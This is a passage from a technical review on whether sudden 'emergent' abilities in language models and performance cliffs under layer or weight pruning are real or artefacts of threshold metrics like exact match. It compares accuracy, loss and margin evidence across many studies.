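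They also rescored three written-answer tests with every metric that BIG-Bench provides for them, including several that give partial credit. The jump appeared under all of them, and they concluded that exact match does not completely explain it. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because a metric can give partial credit and still have a threshold. Two of the partial-credit metrics, BLEU and ROUGE, compare the words and phrases in an answer with those in a reference answer. Schaeffer and colleagues simulated BLEU and a version of ROUGE, and found that both fall sharply when the error rate per token rises slightly. BLEU multiplies the scores for matching sequences of one, two, three and four words, so an answer with no four-word match scores zero, however many of its single words are right.

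### The case that the metric creates the jump

Schaeffer and colleagues name three causes that could together make steady improvement look sudden. The metric may distort the error rate per token, as exact match and multiple-choice grading do. The test may have too few questions to distinguish a small model's score from zero. There may also be too few large models, so that the whole improvement falls between two neighbouring points on the plot.

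*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) quotes figures for three-digit addition that illustrate the shortage of large models. The log-odds column is calculated from the accuracies.

| Parameters | Accuracy | Log-odds of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 6 billion | 1% | −4.6 |
| 13 billion | 8% | −2.4 |
| 175 billion | 80% | 1.4 |

Accuracy rises by 7 points and then by 72, which looks like a breakthrough partly because the steps in model size are unequal. The first step roughly doubles the size, while the second multiplies it by more than 13. Per tenfold increase in size, the log-odds of a correct answer rise by about 6.4 in the first step and 3.4 in the second, so progress slowed on this scale. There are no results between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so we can't tell whether accuracy climbed steadily across that range or jumped at some point within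 it.

Schaeffer and colleagues begin from scaling laws, the observation that a model's loss on ordinary text falls smoothly as the model grows. They write the loss per token for a model with $N$ parameters as

$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N}{c}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where $c$ is positive and $\alpha$ is negative. Feeding this smooth loss into the exact-match formula produces curves that look like the published jumps. The power law is only for illustration, and any smooth decline would do.

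They then tested the idea by having four models in the GPT-3 family, ranging from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. For answers four or five digits long, exact-match accuracy jumped at the largest model. The same outputs improved smoothly when scored by token edit distance, the number of tokens someone would have to insert, delete or replace to correct the answer. By generating more test questions, they also found that even the smallest models were right more often than chance. Accuracy fell with answer length roughly as the formula predicts.

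"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" analysed published BIG-Bench results for models that outsiders could not query. At most five of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics showed possible emergence, as judged by an emergence score. Because that score only suggests emergence, the paper also used a list of emergent abilities that a researcher had labelled by hand. More than 92 percent of those abilities appeared under two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grade.

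That percentage would be more informative if we also knew what share of all BIG-Bench results use the two metrics. If most results used them, most claimed jumps would appear under them, whatever caused the jumps. Schaeffer and colleagues partly address this by noting that BIG-Bench often scores a task with several metrics, and that the task's other metrics usually show no jump. They add that with at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, some combinations may look abrupt by chance.

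They could also rescore LaMDA because BIG-Bench makes its outputs available. When they applied the Brier score to tasks where LaMDA's performance had jumped under multiple-choice grading, the jumps disappeared. For a question with two outcomes, the Brier score is the squared difference between 1 and the probability given to the right outcome.

Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues created jumps on purpose in image models, where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead measured the share of images with an error below a chosen cutoff, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly. They got the same effect in image classifiers by giving credit only when a network labelled every image in a group correctly. These experiments prove that a metric alone can produce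 a jump, but they can't show that it produced any particular jump in a language model. Schaeffer and colleagues say explicitly that language models may still have emergent abilities.

### Objections and a tipping point in the loss

Berti and colleagues dispute much of this evidence in their survey. They object, for example, that token edit distance is a poor measure of arithmetic. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724. If each digit is one token, a model that answers 2724 is only one token away from the right answer but is off by 7,000. This objection is fair when the metric is used to grade arithmetic, but it matters less for judging whether a model's outputs changed suddenly, because a model that gets more digits right is changing even if its answers remain useless.

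They also object to the logarithmic axis in the plots with extra test questions. A rise from 10 to 100 percent looks like one modest step among several on that axis, but a user of the model would notice an enormous difference. The disagreement is partly about what "sudden" means, because forecasters want a scale on which the next model is predictable, while users care about whether answers are right or wrong.

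They also object to the emergence score. By their account, Schaeffer and colleagues counted a case as emergent only if its emergence score exceeded 100. Suppose four models of increasing size score 5, 10, 20 and 90 percent on a task. The range is 85 points, and the steps are 5, 10 and 70, with a median of 10. The emergence score is therefore 85/10, or 8.5, far below the cutoff even though the last step accounts for 82 percent of the change.

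The score also depends on the number of models. If performance rises in equal steps, the score equals the number of steps, which is 3 for four models and 8 for nine. A straight line through nine models thus scores almost the same as Berti and colleagues' jump. To pass 100 with four models, two of the three steps would each have to be smaller than a hundredth of the total range. A fixed cutoff therefore makes little sense across model families of different sizes. This weakens the finding that at most five metrics show emergence, but not the 92 percent figure, which is based on hand labels.

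A more direct challenge comes from Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), who changed the horizontal axis in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, saved copies during training, and plotted each copy's test scores against its loss on the training text, called pretraining loss. Copies with the same loss did about equally well, whatever their size. On eight of the twelve tests, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to climb. Those four were MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects; C-Eval, a similar Chinese exam; and the English and Chinese versions of a set of school mathematics problems.

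Du and colleagues rescored the two exams with the probability of the correct option and with the Brier score, and the tipping point remained. The Brier score did improve before the tipping point, but they argue that this was not progress on the exam. For example, on a test with four equally common answers, a model that always gives option A a probability of 1 gets a Brier score of 0 a quarter of the time and 2 otherwise, an average of 1.5, if the score adds up the squared errors over all options. A model that gives every option 0.25 scores 0.75. Lower is better, so the second model's score is better, but neither model has learned which answer goes with which question.

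They apply the same reasoning to the LaMDA result. If Schaeffer and colleagues divided the Brier score by the number of options, as the low values suggest, then only the largest LaMDA model beat uniform guessing on the four tasks shown. The smooth improvement among the smaller models could then reflect less overconfident guessing. A continuous metric can therefore hide a real change in ability by mixing it with an irrelevant change in confidence.

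However, Du and colleagues found that scores climb gradually after the tipping point rather than jumping. Scores may also rise slightly before it. At 25 percent accuracy, random variation has a standard deviation of about 0.4 points on MMLU's 14,042 questions and about 1.2 points on C-Eval's 1,346, so small gains could go unnoticed. They tried continuous metrics only on the exams, so exact match could still explain why scores on the mathematics problems start improving late.

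### Sudden changes and differences between runs

Nearly all of these curves have one model at each size. Two models of the same size can differ because of their random seeds, the numbers that determine their starting weights and the order of their training data. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of small transformers that differed only in their seeds to find out how much the seed matters.

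In one experiment, models trained on adding numbers of up to 35 digits were then tested on 40-digit numbers, with 200 seeds at each model size. At many sizes, the models fell into two clusters, one mostly succeeding and the other mostly failing. In a related counting task, the curve for one seed could jump suddenly while the curve for another rose almost in a straight line.

For example, suppose successful models score 90 percent and failed ones 5 percent, and the share of models that succeed at four increasing sizes is 20, 40, 60 and 80 percent. The average score rises evenly, from 22 to 39, 56 and 73 percent, but the most common score jumps from 5 to 90 percent between the second and third sizes. Someone who trains one model at each size will probably see a jump somewhere, even though only the chance of success is changing, and it rises gradually. In Zhao and colleagues' addition experiment,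 both the share of successful runs and their average score mostly rose gradually, but successful runs first appeared abruptly at a minimum size, such as three layers.

To check whether exact match had created the clusters, Zhao and colleagues replaced it with the largest loss on any single token of the answer. The two clusters remained under this metric, which is continuous but still responds to one badly predicted token.

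They also found clusters in a larger language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, an open model with half a billion parameters. They randomised its last attention layer and its output layer, then trained it further on news articles mixed with MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 10 percent of the mix, some of the 80 seeds scored near zero and others scored at or above the 25 percent expected from guessing. The loss also formed clusters, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis of a single cluster. In other mixtures, clusters appeared in the loss but not in accuracy. The loss on the training text formed a single smooth cluster across seeds.

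A score near zero on a four-option exam means the model isn't giving a valid option. A model that hasn't learned the answer format fails on every question, much as it would if a bottleneck were damaged. These clusters are therefore good evidence that a shared prerequisite can be present or absent, but not that models learn many subjects all at once. The format probably doesn't explain Du and colleagues' tipping point, because their models improved from the start on a reading test with a similar multiple-choice format.

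Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for what changes inside a model when an ability appears. They used Pythia, a family of open language models with copies saved at many points in training. They studied ten models at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, each trained from a different random seed. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned to continue a repeated sequence, but some smaller models never did. The ability appeared at different times for different seeds, and earlier on average in larger models.

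The probability of the correct token jumped between two consecutive checkpoints. At the same time, some attention heads switched from spreading their attention almost evenly to focusing on particular earlier tokens. When Baherwani and colleagues copied the new attention patterns into the checkpoint just before the jump, the earlier model could do most of what the later one did. Copying more heads, up to 16, worked better than copying fewer, so the ability depended on several heads together even though it had appeared suddenly.

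Probability can exaggerate a jump, since it stays near zero while the margin is still very negative. But in a simpler experiment, the loss itself changed suddenly. Researchers trained a one-layer transformer to compute 16 output bits, each of which depended on three of the input bits. The total loss stayed flat for long stretches and dropped sharply each time the model learned which inputs mattered for another output bit. When the researchers nudged the model's attention towards the right inputs, it learned the task smoothly and almost at once.

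Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, report a transition in a tiny model trained on Shakespeare that was visible in its vocabulary but not in its loss. This is much weaker evidence, because one of their measures was the number of correctly spelled words. The model wrote one character at a time, and a word counted only if every character was right, so that measure is a form of exact match.

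Recent surveys treat the debate as unsettled. A later revision of Berti and colleagues' survey, which covers work from 2026, describes evidence on both sides. Sun and Wang compared thousands of public models on twelve benchmarks and found no sharp transitions, although pooling so many different models could smooth out jumps within any one family. Gu and colleagues trained models on invented biographies mixed with web text and found sharp transitions even in the loss, both as the models grew and as the share of biographies rose. Berti and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell from a performance curve alone whether an ability is emergent, and should look for an internal mechanism that explains it. Researchers haven't done this for most of the 137 abilities on one published list.

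In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that researchers can predict a model's overall loss before training it, but that sudden transitions prevent them from predicting individual abilities in the same way. They also cite van der Wal and others, who found that abilities generally appear at similar stages of training across random seeds, though some runs differ substantially. The role of chance therefore seems to vary with the task and the model. Most claims to have found early signs of a transition come from looking back at finished training runs, so they haven't yet been tested as predictions.

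### Growing a model and ablating one

Growth curves and ablation curves both plot a metric against something the researcher varies, so the choice of metric can make either look abrupt. If a model's margin on a question passes smoothly through zero, accuracy on that question will jump, whether the margin changed because the model grew or because someone removed a layer. Rescoring the same outputs with a continuous metric is a sensible check for both kinds of curve.

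Some of the checks are easier with ablation. Filling the gap between a 13-billion-parameter model and a 175-billion-parameter one requires training more large models, but a researcher who sees a sudden fall between the eighth removal and the twelfth only has to test the three points in between. Rerunning an ablation with a new random order of removal also takes much less compute than training a model from another seed.

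To call a jump a mirage is to claim both that the metric can turn a smooth change into a jump and that the underlying change was smooth. For growing models, scaling laws support the second claim, at least for loss averaged over ordinary text. They are weaker evidence about loss on a particular task, as Gu and colleagues' results on biographies show. Ablation has no comparable law predicting that loss rises smoothly as parts are removed, so a researcher can't dismiss a sudden fall in accuracy just because accuracy has a threshold. The researcher has to measure the loss or the margin on the damaged networks.

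A growth curve also has a natural order, from small models to large ones, while the researcher chooses the order of an ablation curve. If ten components add 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0 to a margin, with no interaction between them, removing all ten lowers the margin by 5.5. The first five removals account for 27 percent of that damage if the smallest components go first, and 73 percent if the largest go first. The first curve gets steeper and the second flattens out, although the network, the metric and the final damage are the same. A network with 24 layers has about 16.8 million combinations of missing layers, counting the intact network, and a single curve passes through only 25 of them.

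Du and colleagues' choice of axis suggests a partial remedy. A researcher could remove components in several different orders and plot performance on one behaviour against the damaged network's overall loss. If all the points fell on one curve, the behaviour would seem to depend on the total amount of damage. If different orders gave different curves, the behaviour would depend on which components were missing. This would distinguish a behaviour that fails early from a network that is failing in general, though it wouldn't by itself identify a bottleneck.

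The two kinds of curve also measure different kinds of network. Each point on a growth curve is a model trained at that size. A small model can learn to use its limited capacity for the most useful patterns, and its later layers have adapted to what its earlier layers produce. An ablated network has not been trained to work without the removed parts. Its remaining layers may receive inputs unlike any in training, and can fail even if the information they need is still there. A sudden drop in performance, even when measured by the loss, could therefore mean that the network lost something essential or that its remaining layers could not process the altered inputs. Further training after each removal would reduce the second problem, but it would also let the network learn to replace what was removed.

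For the same reason, we can't read an ablation curve as a growth curve in reverse. Baherwani and colleagues' models gained an ability suddenly, but the ability was spread over several heads, so removing those heads one at a time might weaken it gradually. Barez and colleagues make a related point about induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by looking back at what followed the last time. Ablating an induction head in a finished model can show that the model needs the head at that stage of training, but not that the model gained the ability because such heads formed.

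Every point on an ablation curve comes from the same trained network, so differences between seeds cannot explain a jump within the curve. They do limit how far the curve generalizes to other networks. Zhao and colleagues also trained transformers to turn statements into questions, using examples that fit both the correct grammatical rule and a simpler rule based on word order. Most of their six-layer models learned the grammatical rule, but some learned the other one from the same data. An ablation curve from one of these models would reflect the rule it had learned, so a different seed could give a different curve.

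## Removing layers and weights from language models

Deleting a third or more of the layers in some language models has little effect on their exam scores, but deleting a few more can reduce the scores to the level of guessing. Such results are common because engineers prune models to make them cheaper to run. Some studies also measured the loss of the same pruned models, which helps to check whether the drop is abrupt only because performance was measured by accuracy. Many trained the models further after pruning, which complicates the check.

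### A cliff in accuracy and a slope in loss

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, deleted blocks of consecutive layers from seven open models with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters. If the residual stream is nearly the same before and after a block, deleting the block should do little harm. For each possible block of $n$ layers, they compared the vector entering it with the vector leaving it, at the last token of a text:

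$$d = \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\left(\frac{x^{(\ell)}\cdot x^{(\ell+n)}}{\|x^{(\ell)}\|\,\|x^{(\ell+n)}\|}\right)$$

The distance $d$ is 0 when the two vectors point the same way. The researchers averaged $d$ over many texts and deleted the block of layers with the smallest average. This block was usually among the deeper layers but rarely included the last one.

After a deletion, the next layer receives a vector from much earlier in the network than the one it was trained on. To repair this mismatch, Gromov and colleagues briefly trained the pruned models on C4, a large collection of web text. This step, which they call "healing", used 164 or 328 million tokens and adjusted only a small set of added weights.

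As Gromov and colleagues removed more layers, accuracy on the MMLU exam stayed nearly flat and then fell sharply to 25 percent, the score for guessing among four options. The fall came with 45 to 55 percent of layers removed in the Llama-2 models, 35 percent in Mistral 7B, 25 percent in Phi-2 and 20 percent in the Qwen models. Healing raised accuracy modestly and delayed the fall slightly. The healed models' loss on C4 rose slowly and linearly, with no jump where MMLU accuracy fell. In Llama-2-70B it was still rising slowly with 80 percent of the layers removed. Gromov and colleagues note that this fits the argument of Schaeffer and colleagues that a jump in one metric may not appear in another.

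The clear contrast between accuracy and loss appears only in the healed models, which were retrained after pruning. Before healing, the loss also moved fairly sharply towards the level of random guessing, at about the same pruning levels as accuracy. The smooth loss curve is therefore due in large part to the retraining. The sharp turn before healing doesn't prove that the underlying damage was sudden, since a steady decline in margins also bends a loss curve upwards.

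The comparison also changes the task along with the metric, because accuracy is measured on exam questions (MMLU) and loss on web text (C4). Healing, the retraining after pruning, used C4 too. With the same pruning, giving the weights added during healing less freedom improved Mistral 7B's MMLU accuracy but worsened its C4 loss, so MMLU accuracy is not simply a thresholded version of C4 loss.

Accuracy doesn't always drop abruptly as layers are removed. HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a scene, has four options like MMLU, but Llama-2-70B's accuracy on it declined from the first deletions. So did its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. On MMLU, accuracy stayed flat at first, even when the model wrote out its reasoning before answering. This might be because the model initially favoured the correct answers by a wide margin, or because the deleted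 layers did not supply the knowledge it needed. Accuracy alone cannot separate these explanations.

For each block size, the method searches anew for the best block to remove, so the eleven-layer block does not necessarily contain the ten-layer block. A drop between neighbouring points on the horizontal axis may therefore come from switching to a different part of the network rather than from removing one more layer.

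A fair test would take pruned models without retraining them, keep the same MMLU questions, and score each question by its margin or by the probability of the correct option. The threshold would explain a sudden drop in accuracy if the margins declined steadily, but not if they also dropped suddenly.

### Margins on the same questions

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Performance Collapse in Layer-Pruned Large Language Models via Decision Representation Transitions*, come closest to this test. They pruned Llama3-8B, Llama2-7B and Qwen3-4B without retraining and tracked margins on HellaSwag and on the easy and hard parts of ARC, a set of school science questions. For MMLU they report only accuracy. Their "decision margin" is

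$$D_l = \text{average over questions of } \left[z_{\text{correct}} - z_{\text{best rival}}\right]$$

where each $z$ is a logit. This is the usual margin averaged over questions, except that the rivals are only the listed options, not every token the model could produce. They calculate it at every layer $l$ by applying the model's final normalisation and output matrix to the residual stream at that point, as if the network ended there.

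In the intact models, the decision margin is negative in the early layers and turns positive at what Shi and colleagues call the transition point. The transition point is layer 18 of 32 in Llama3-8B, layer 19 of 32 in Llama2-7B and layer 30 of 36 in Qwen3-4B. They call the layers before it the silent phase and the layers after it the decisive phase. The difference may be smaller than these names suggest, because an earlier layer could already hold the answer in a form that the output matrix can't decode.

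They then removed layers one at a time, choosing the layer that changed its input least. Accuracy held up at first, then collapsed. They attribute the collapse to pruning that reaches the silent phase, after which the remaining layers can no longer bring the margin above zero. They conclude that gradual loss of information does not explain the collapse.

Their own measurements are also consistent with more gradual damage. As more layers were removed, the margin at the final layer of Llama3-8B and Qwen3-4B fell monotonically, and past a certain point it stayed negative. This doesn't establish that the damage was steady, because a monotonic fall can still include one very large drop. But steady damage would also shrink the margin to zero and make a threshold metric like accuracy collapse. Measuring how much of the margin's total fall happened in its largest single step would help to decide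 between the two explanations.

The sign of the average decision margin is itself a threshold, and a negative average doesn't mean that the model has lost the ability to choose. If six questions have margins of 1 and four have margins of −2, the average is −0.2, yet the model gets 60 percent of the questions right. Similarly, when Shi and colleagues removed only layers 17 and 18 from Llama3-8B, the average margin fell below zero, but the model still answered 55 percent of the hard ARC questions correctly, about twice the rate for guessing.

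Across pairs of model and test, the transition point had a correlation of −0.96 with the pruning level at which accuracy collapsed. Models whose margin turned positive later tended to collapse at lower pruning levels. But the data points come from only three models, each tested on several benchmarks, so they are not independent. The two Llama models also have almost the same transition point, so much of the correlation may simply reflect the difference between them and Qwen3-4B.

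Qwen3-4B also fits the explanation imperfectly. The fourth layer removed was layer 2, deep inside the silent phase, but Shi and colleagues list the model at that pruning level, 11.1 percent, among those that had not collapsed. Removing a layer from the silent phase is evidently not enough to cause a collapse, although removing several may be.

Their procedure also favours a long flat stretch in the curve. If removing a layer lowers accuracy too much, the algorithm abandons that sequence and restarts from a different set of missing layers. For example, when the number of missing layers in Llama3-8B goes from seven to eight, the algorithm restores layers 18, 19 and 20 and removes layers 25 to 28 instead. This is a sensible way to find out how much pruning a model can survive, but it makes the curve less useful for judging abruptness because the algorithm has avoided some of the earlier drops.

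Shi and colleagues call the transition region a bottleneck. Their accuracy figures for Llama3-8B, in percent, allow a rough test of that description:

| Layers removed | ARC, hard part | HellaSwag | MMLU | PIQA | WinoGrande | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 72.3 | 47.4 | 57.0 | 80.6 | 58.1 | 81.2 |
| 18 | 81.7 | 65.0 | 61.4 | 80.9 | 56.8 | 78.6 |
| 19 | 82.7 | 71.9 | 64.7 | 79.9 | 58.1 | 81.0 |
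| 17 and 18 | 55.0 | 37.6 | 41.4 | 77.1 | 57.5 | 78.0 |
| 18 and 19 | 65.7 | 51.0 | 54.5 | 79.5 | 57.2 | 77.8 |

Removing layers 17 and 18 greatly lowered scores on ARC, HellaSwag and MMLU, but barely affected those on PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) or BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage). Scores on WinoGrande, a test of resolving pronouns, also barely changed, but they were close to chance throughout. If every decision passed through these layers, PIQA and BoolQ scores should have dropped too. The three tests with large drops mostly offer four options per question, and the other three offer two. These layers may therefore be a shared part for one type of question, helping the model select among several labelled options, rather than a shared part for its knowledge in general.

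The model scores about 82 percent on the hard ARC questions with either layer 18 or layer 19 removed, but 66 percent with both removed. Each layer might compensate for the loss of the other, or each removal might reduce the margins by a similar amount, with many falling below zero only after the second removal. Comparing the margins after the single and double removals would distinguish these explanations.

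The collapsed models also tend to pick the same option whatever the question. Because this bias is shared across questions, it could make many answers wrong at once. It could still grow gradually, with accuracy collapsing only once the bias outweighs the question's effect on the model's choice.

Scoring the questions by probability instead of by margin can make a damaged model look better. *Fragile Knowledge, Robust Instruction-Following* (2025) narrowed the layers of a small Llama model and tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The test's MC1 score is how often the model ranks the single correct answer first, and its MC2 score is the average share of probability the model puts on the true answers. As MMLU accuracy fell, MC1 barely changed, from 0.234 to 0.238, but MC2 rose from 0.377 to 0.466. MC2 probably rose because pruning flattened the model's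 probability distribution over the answers. If half of the listed answers are true and a model puts only 0.3 of its probability on them, spreading the probability evenly would raise that to 0.5 without any gain in knowledge.

Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, measured accuracy and confidence on the same questions while removing up to 16 attention layers from five models. They left the MLP layers in place and did no retraining. On the easy ARC questions, Llama-3 8B's accuracy fell from 81.5 percent with all layers intact to 80.6 after eight removals, 78.1 after twelve and 56.4 after sixteen. Its calibration error, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy, generally grew as they removed more layers. On some other tests, the calibration error fluctuated while accuracy was fairly stable.

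Calibration error detects damage that accuracy misses, but it can't replace the margin because it grows whether the model becomes too confident or not confident enough, and it can shrink when confidence and accuracy fall together. Tropeano and colleagues saw this in Qwen-3 models on sentiment tests.

Their accuracy figures are more informative about shared parts. With sixteen attention layers removed, Llama-3 8B lost 25 points on the easy ARC questions and 29 on classifying film reviews, but only 1 on BoolQ. Mistral 7B lost 34 points on BoolQ with the same number removed. Tasks evidently do not all fail together, and a task that survives in one model may be among the worst affected in another.

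### Arithmetic with one layer missing

Pruned models usually lose more on tasks where they must write out a solution than on multiple-choice questions. Exact-match scoring might explain this, since a long solution has many steps where an error could make the final answer wrong. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* by reducing the answer to a single token.

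One experiment tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 200 problems such as "What is (7 + 5) - 6?" and considered only the ten digits as answers. Layers were removed one at a time, each put back before the next was removed, and the model was not retrained. For each missing layer, the experiment measured the log-probability of the correct digit and how often that digit ranked first. Both fell substantially when a layer near the middle was missing. Removing layers in the same region also damaged performance on GSM8K.

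Each answer is one token, so errors can't compound over a solution. The accuracy threshold also can't cause the fall in log-probability. In this case, a continuous metric and a threshold metric both show, on the same questions and in networks that were not retrained, that certain layers matter for arithmetic.

The horizontal axis shows which layer is missing, not how many, so a sharp dip means only that one layer matters more than its neighbours. Performance could still decline suddenly or gradually as more layers are removed, and Shrestha and colleagues say they don't expect the effects of removing single layers to simply add up.

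Losing basic arithmetic has a large effect on longer answers. In one example, a pruned model correctly planned how to calculate a farmer's weekly egg production, but multiplied 32 by 6 and got 364 instead of 192. It then multiplied 364 by 7 and got that wrong too. Exact match gives this solution zero, the same score it would give a page of nonsense.

The layers whose removal did the most damage differed between maths and code, and between models. Removing layer 23 from a Qwen model, for example, caused a surge of unmatched parentheses in its code. The models mostly kept their ability to summarise news articles. These effects are sharp but local, and they look more like several specialised dependencies than one state that every task uses.

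### Claims of a critical threshold in weight pruning

Researchers who remove individual weights or neurons also report sudden collapses, which they sometimes describe as phase transitions. *Capability-Guided Compression* (Gupta, 2026) summarises work by Ma and colleagues that places "phase transition points" at 30 to 45 percent for structured pruning, which removes whole units, and 55 to 65 percent for unstructured pruning, which removes single weights. Gupta attributes the collapse to redundancy suddenly running out, but does not say which metrics were used to find these ranges. The ranges are therefore hard to interpret, since the location of a steep fall can depend on the metric.

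Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026) make a similar claim in *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* and give enough figures to check it. They report a robustness threshold at 15 to 20 percent of neurons removed, beyond which performance declines much more steeply. They removed neurons from the MLP layers of four Qwen models specialised for maths or code, starting with those least selective for the model's own task. They scored maths by exact match on GSM8K and code by the share of programs that passed a set of tests.

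The table shows the abruptness of their results, defined earlier as the largest step as a share of the total change. Seven equal steps would give an abruptness of 0.14.

| Model | Intact score (%) | Score with 35% removed (%) | Largest drop between | Abruptness | Abruptness after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, 7 billion | 94.5 | 57.9 | 25% and 30% | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Maths, 1.5 billion | 84.0 | 22.4 | 30% and 35% | 0.41 | 0.37 |
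| Code, 7 billion | 85.4 | 43.3 | 15% and 20%, 25% and 30% | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| Code, 1.5 billion | 62.8 | 6.7 | 0% and 5% | 0.27 | 0.44 |

None of the four models drops more at the proposed threshold than at every other step. The maths models fall fastest after the threshold, the larger code model declines fairly evenly, and the smaller code model loses most in the first step. The code test has only 164 problems, so some of the variation is probably noise. Siam and colleagues do not report loss or margin for the maths and code tasks, so it is unclear whether the steeper declines come from the network or from scoring by exact match and pass-or-fail tests.

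The count of runaway outputs jumps more sharply. With 25 percent of neurons removed, the larger maths model failed to stop properly on 46 percent of problems, and with 30 percent removed it failed on almost all of them. It still solved 69 percent of the problems, because it often reached the right answer before it began repeating itself. Every answer needs the same end-of-text token, so a single failure could plausibly affect all of them. But the model always picks its top-scoring token, so if the end token leads by a similar margin on every problem, a steady decline in that margin would produce the same jump.

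Pesce, He and Caldarelli (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Neural Networks Pruning*, make a more formal claim about small networks that classify images of handwritten characters. They removed the smallest weights in 5,000 steps and fine-tuned the network after each one. Accuracy stayed almost constant until only about 1 percent of the connections remained, then collapsed. Near that point they fitted

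$$A \propto (p - p_c)^{\mu}$$

where $A$ is accuracy, $p$ is the share of connections left, $p_c$ is the critical share and $\mu$ sets the shape of the fall. This is the form of a second-order phase transition, in which a quantity changes continuously but can become very steep near the critical point. Even on its own terms, then, the claim is not that performance vanishes in one jump.

They fitted the same form to "prediction entropy", which measures how evenly the network's top choices are spread over the ten classes. Both quantities depend only on which class scores highest. Their third measure, "outcome entropy", is continuous and uses the network's full probabilities:

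$$\mathrm{OE} = \text{average over images of } \left[-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right]$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of class $i$. It had not reached its maximum even after accuracy and prediction entropy had bottomed out. Pesce and colleagues suggest that some information still passes through the collapsed network. Outcome entropy ignores which class is correct, however, so a confident mistake counts the same as a confident right answer. A loss or margin curve would be a better test of whether the collapse goes beyond the top choice.

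In *Breaking the Compression Barrier*, Liu, Praveen and Sheng (2026) argue that a "performance cliff" is an intrinsic property of a model, because they find one under both one-shot and iterative pruning. The cliff appears at about 98 percent of weights removed in the image classifier VGG16, or about 90 percent with structured pruning, and at about 60 percent in a vision transformer. All of these curves plot accuracy, so they can't rule out an effect of the metric.

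Their rule for detecting a cliff is also quite sensitive. It looks for a point where

$$A(s_{i+1}) - 2A(s_i) + A(s_{i-1}) < -0.5$$

with $A(s_i)$ the accuracy, in percent, at the $i$-th pruning level. A sequence of 93, 92.5 and 91.4 percent gives −0.6 and would already count as the onset of collapse.

Liu and colleagues look inside the networks and find that the damage is concentrated in a few layers. In VGG16, for example, more than 55 percent of the activations in two late layers had changed sign, compared with 28 percent in the layer after them. But their main comparison is between one network before the cliff, at 94.2 percent pruning, and one well after it, at 99.5 percent, so it doesn't show whether those layers failed gradually or all at once.

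| Study | Metrics behind the claim | Retraining | Continuous metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siam and colleagues | Exact match; programs passing tests | Results before and after | None for the maths and code tasks |
| Pesce and colleagues | Accuracy; prediction entropy | After every pruning step | Outcome entropy, which ignores the correct class |
| Liu and colleagues | Accuracy | After restoring some weights | Similarity of internal activations, not loss or margin |

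### How retraining changes the curve

Loss sometimes rises steeply when researchers prune weights without retraining. *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (2026) gives perplexities on Wikipedia text for OPT-125M, a small language model, under several pruning methods. The table compares SparseGPT, which removes the weights in one pass, with the paper's own method, which prunes gradually while adapting the model. The losses are calculated from the perplexities.

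| Weights removed | Perplexity, one pass | Loss, one pass | Perplexity, gradual | Loss, gradual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 37.0 | 3.61 | 30.8 | 3.43 |
| 60% | 58.8 | 4.07 | 35.1 | 3.56 |
| 70% | 234 | 5.45 | 42.9 | 3.76 |
| 80% | 2,090 | 7.64 | 59.0 | 4.08 |
| 90% | 6,987 | 8.85 | 79.8 | 4.38 |

In the one-pass column, 70 percent of the rise in perplexity comes in the last step. Measured by loss, the largest step comes earlier, between 70 and 80 percent pruning, and accounts for 42 percent of the rise. The model breaks down badly on either scale, but the choice of metric changes where the damage looks worst. With gradual pruning and retraining, the loss rises by less than 1 nat over the same range, compared with more than 5 for one-pass pruning, and the largest step accounts for about a third of the rise. The two methods may also remove different weights, so retraining may not explain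 the whole difference.

Retraining can greatly increase the share of weights a model can lose before it collapses, so a collapse point found without retraining is not a fixed limit on how small the model can be. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) reports that one-shot pruning collapses when it removes 95 to 99 percent of the weights in Llama-2 and Qwen models. At 99 percent, SparseGPT with retraining brought Llama-2-7B's perplexity down to 35.5, and the paper's own method reached 19.7.

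Retraining does not always smooth a curve. Fine-tuning by Siam and colleagues greatly reduced the total damage to all four models, but abruptness fell for the two maths models and rose for the two code models. In Pesce and colleagues' image classifiers, performance declined rapidly without fine-tuning, and the sharp transition was hard to see. Fine-tuning after each step kept accuracy high for much longer, which helped create the flat stretch before the sharp drop.

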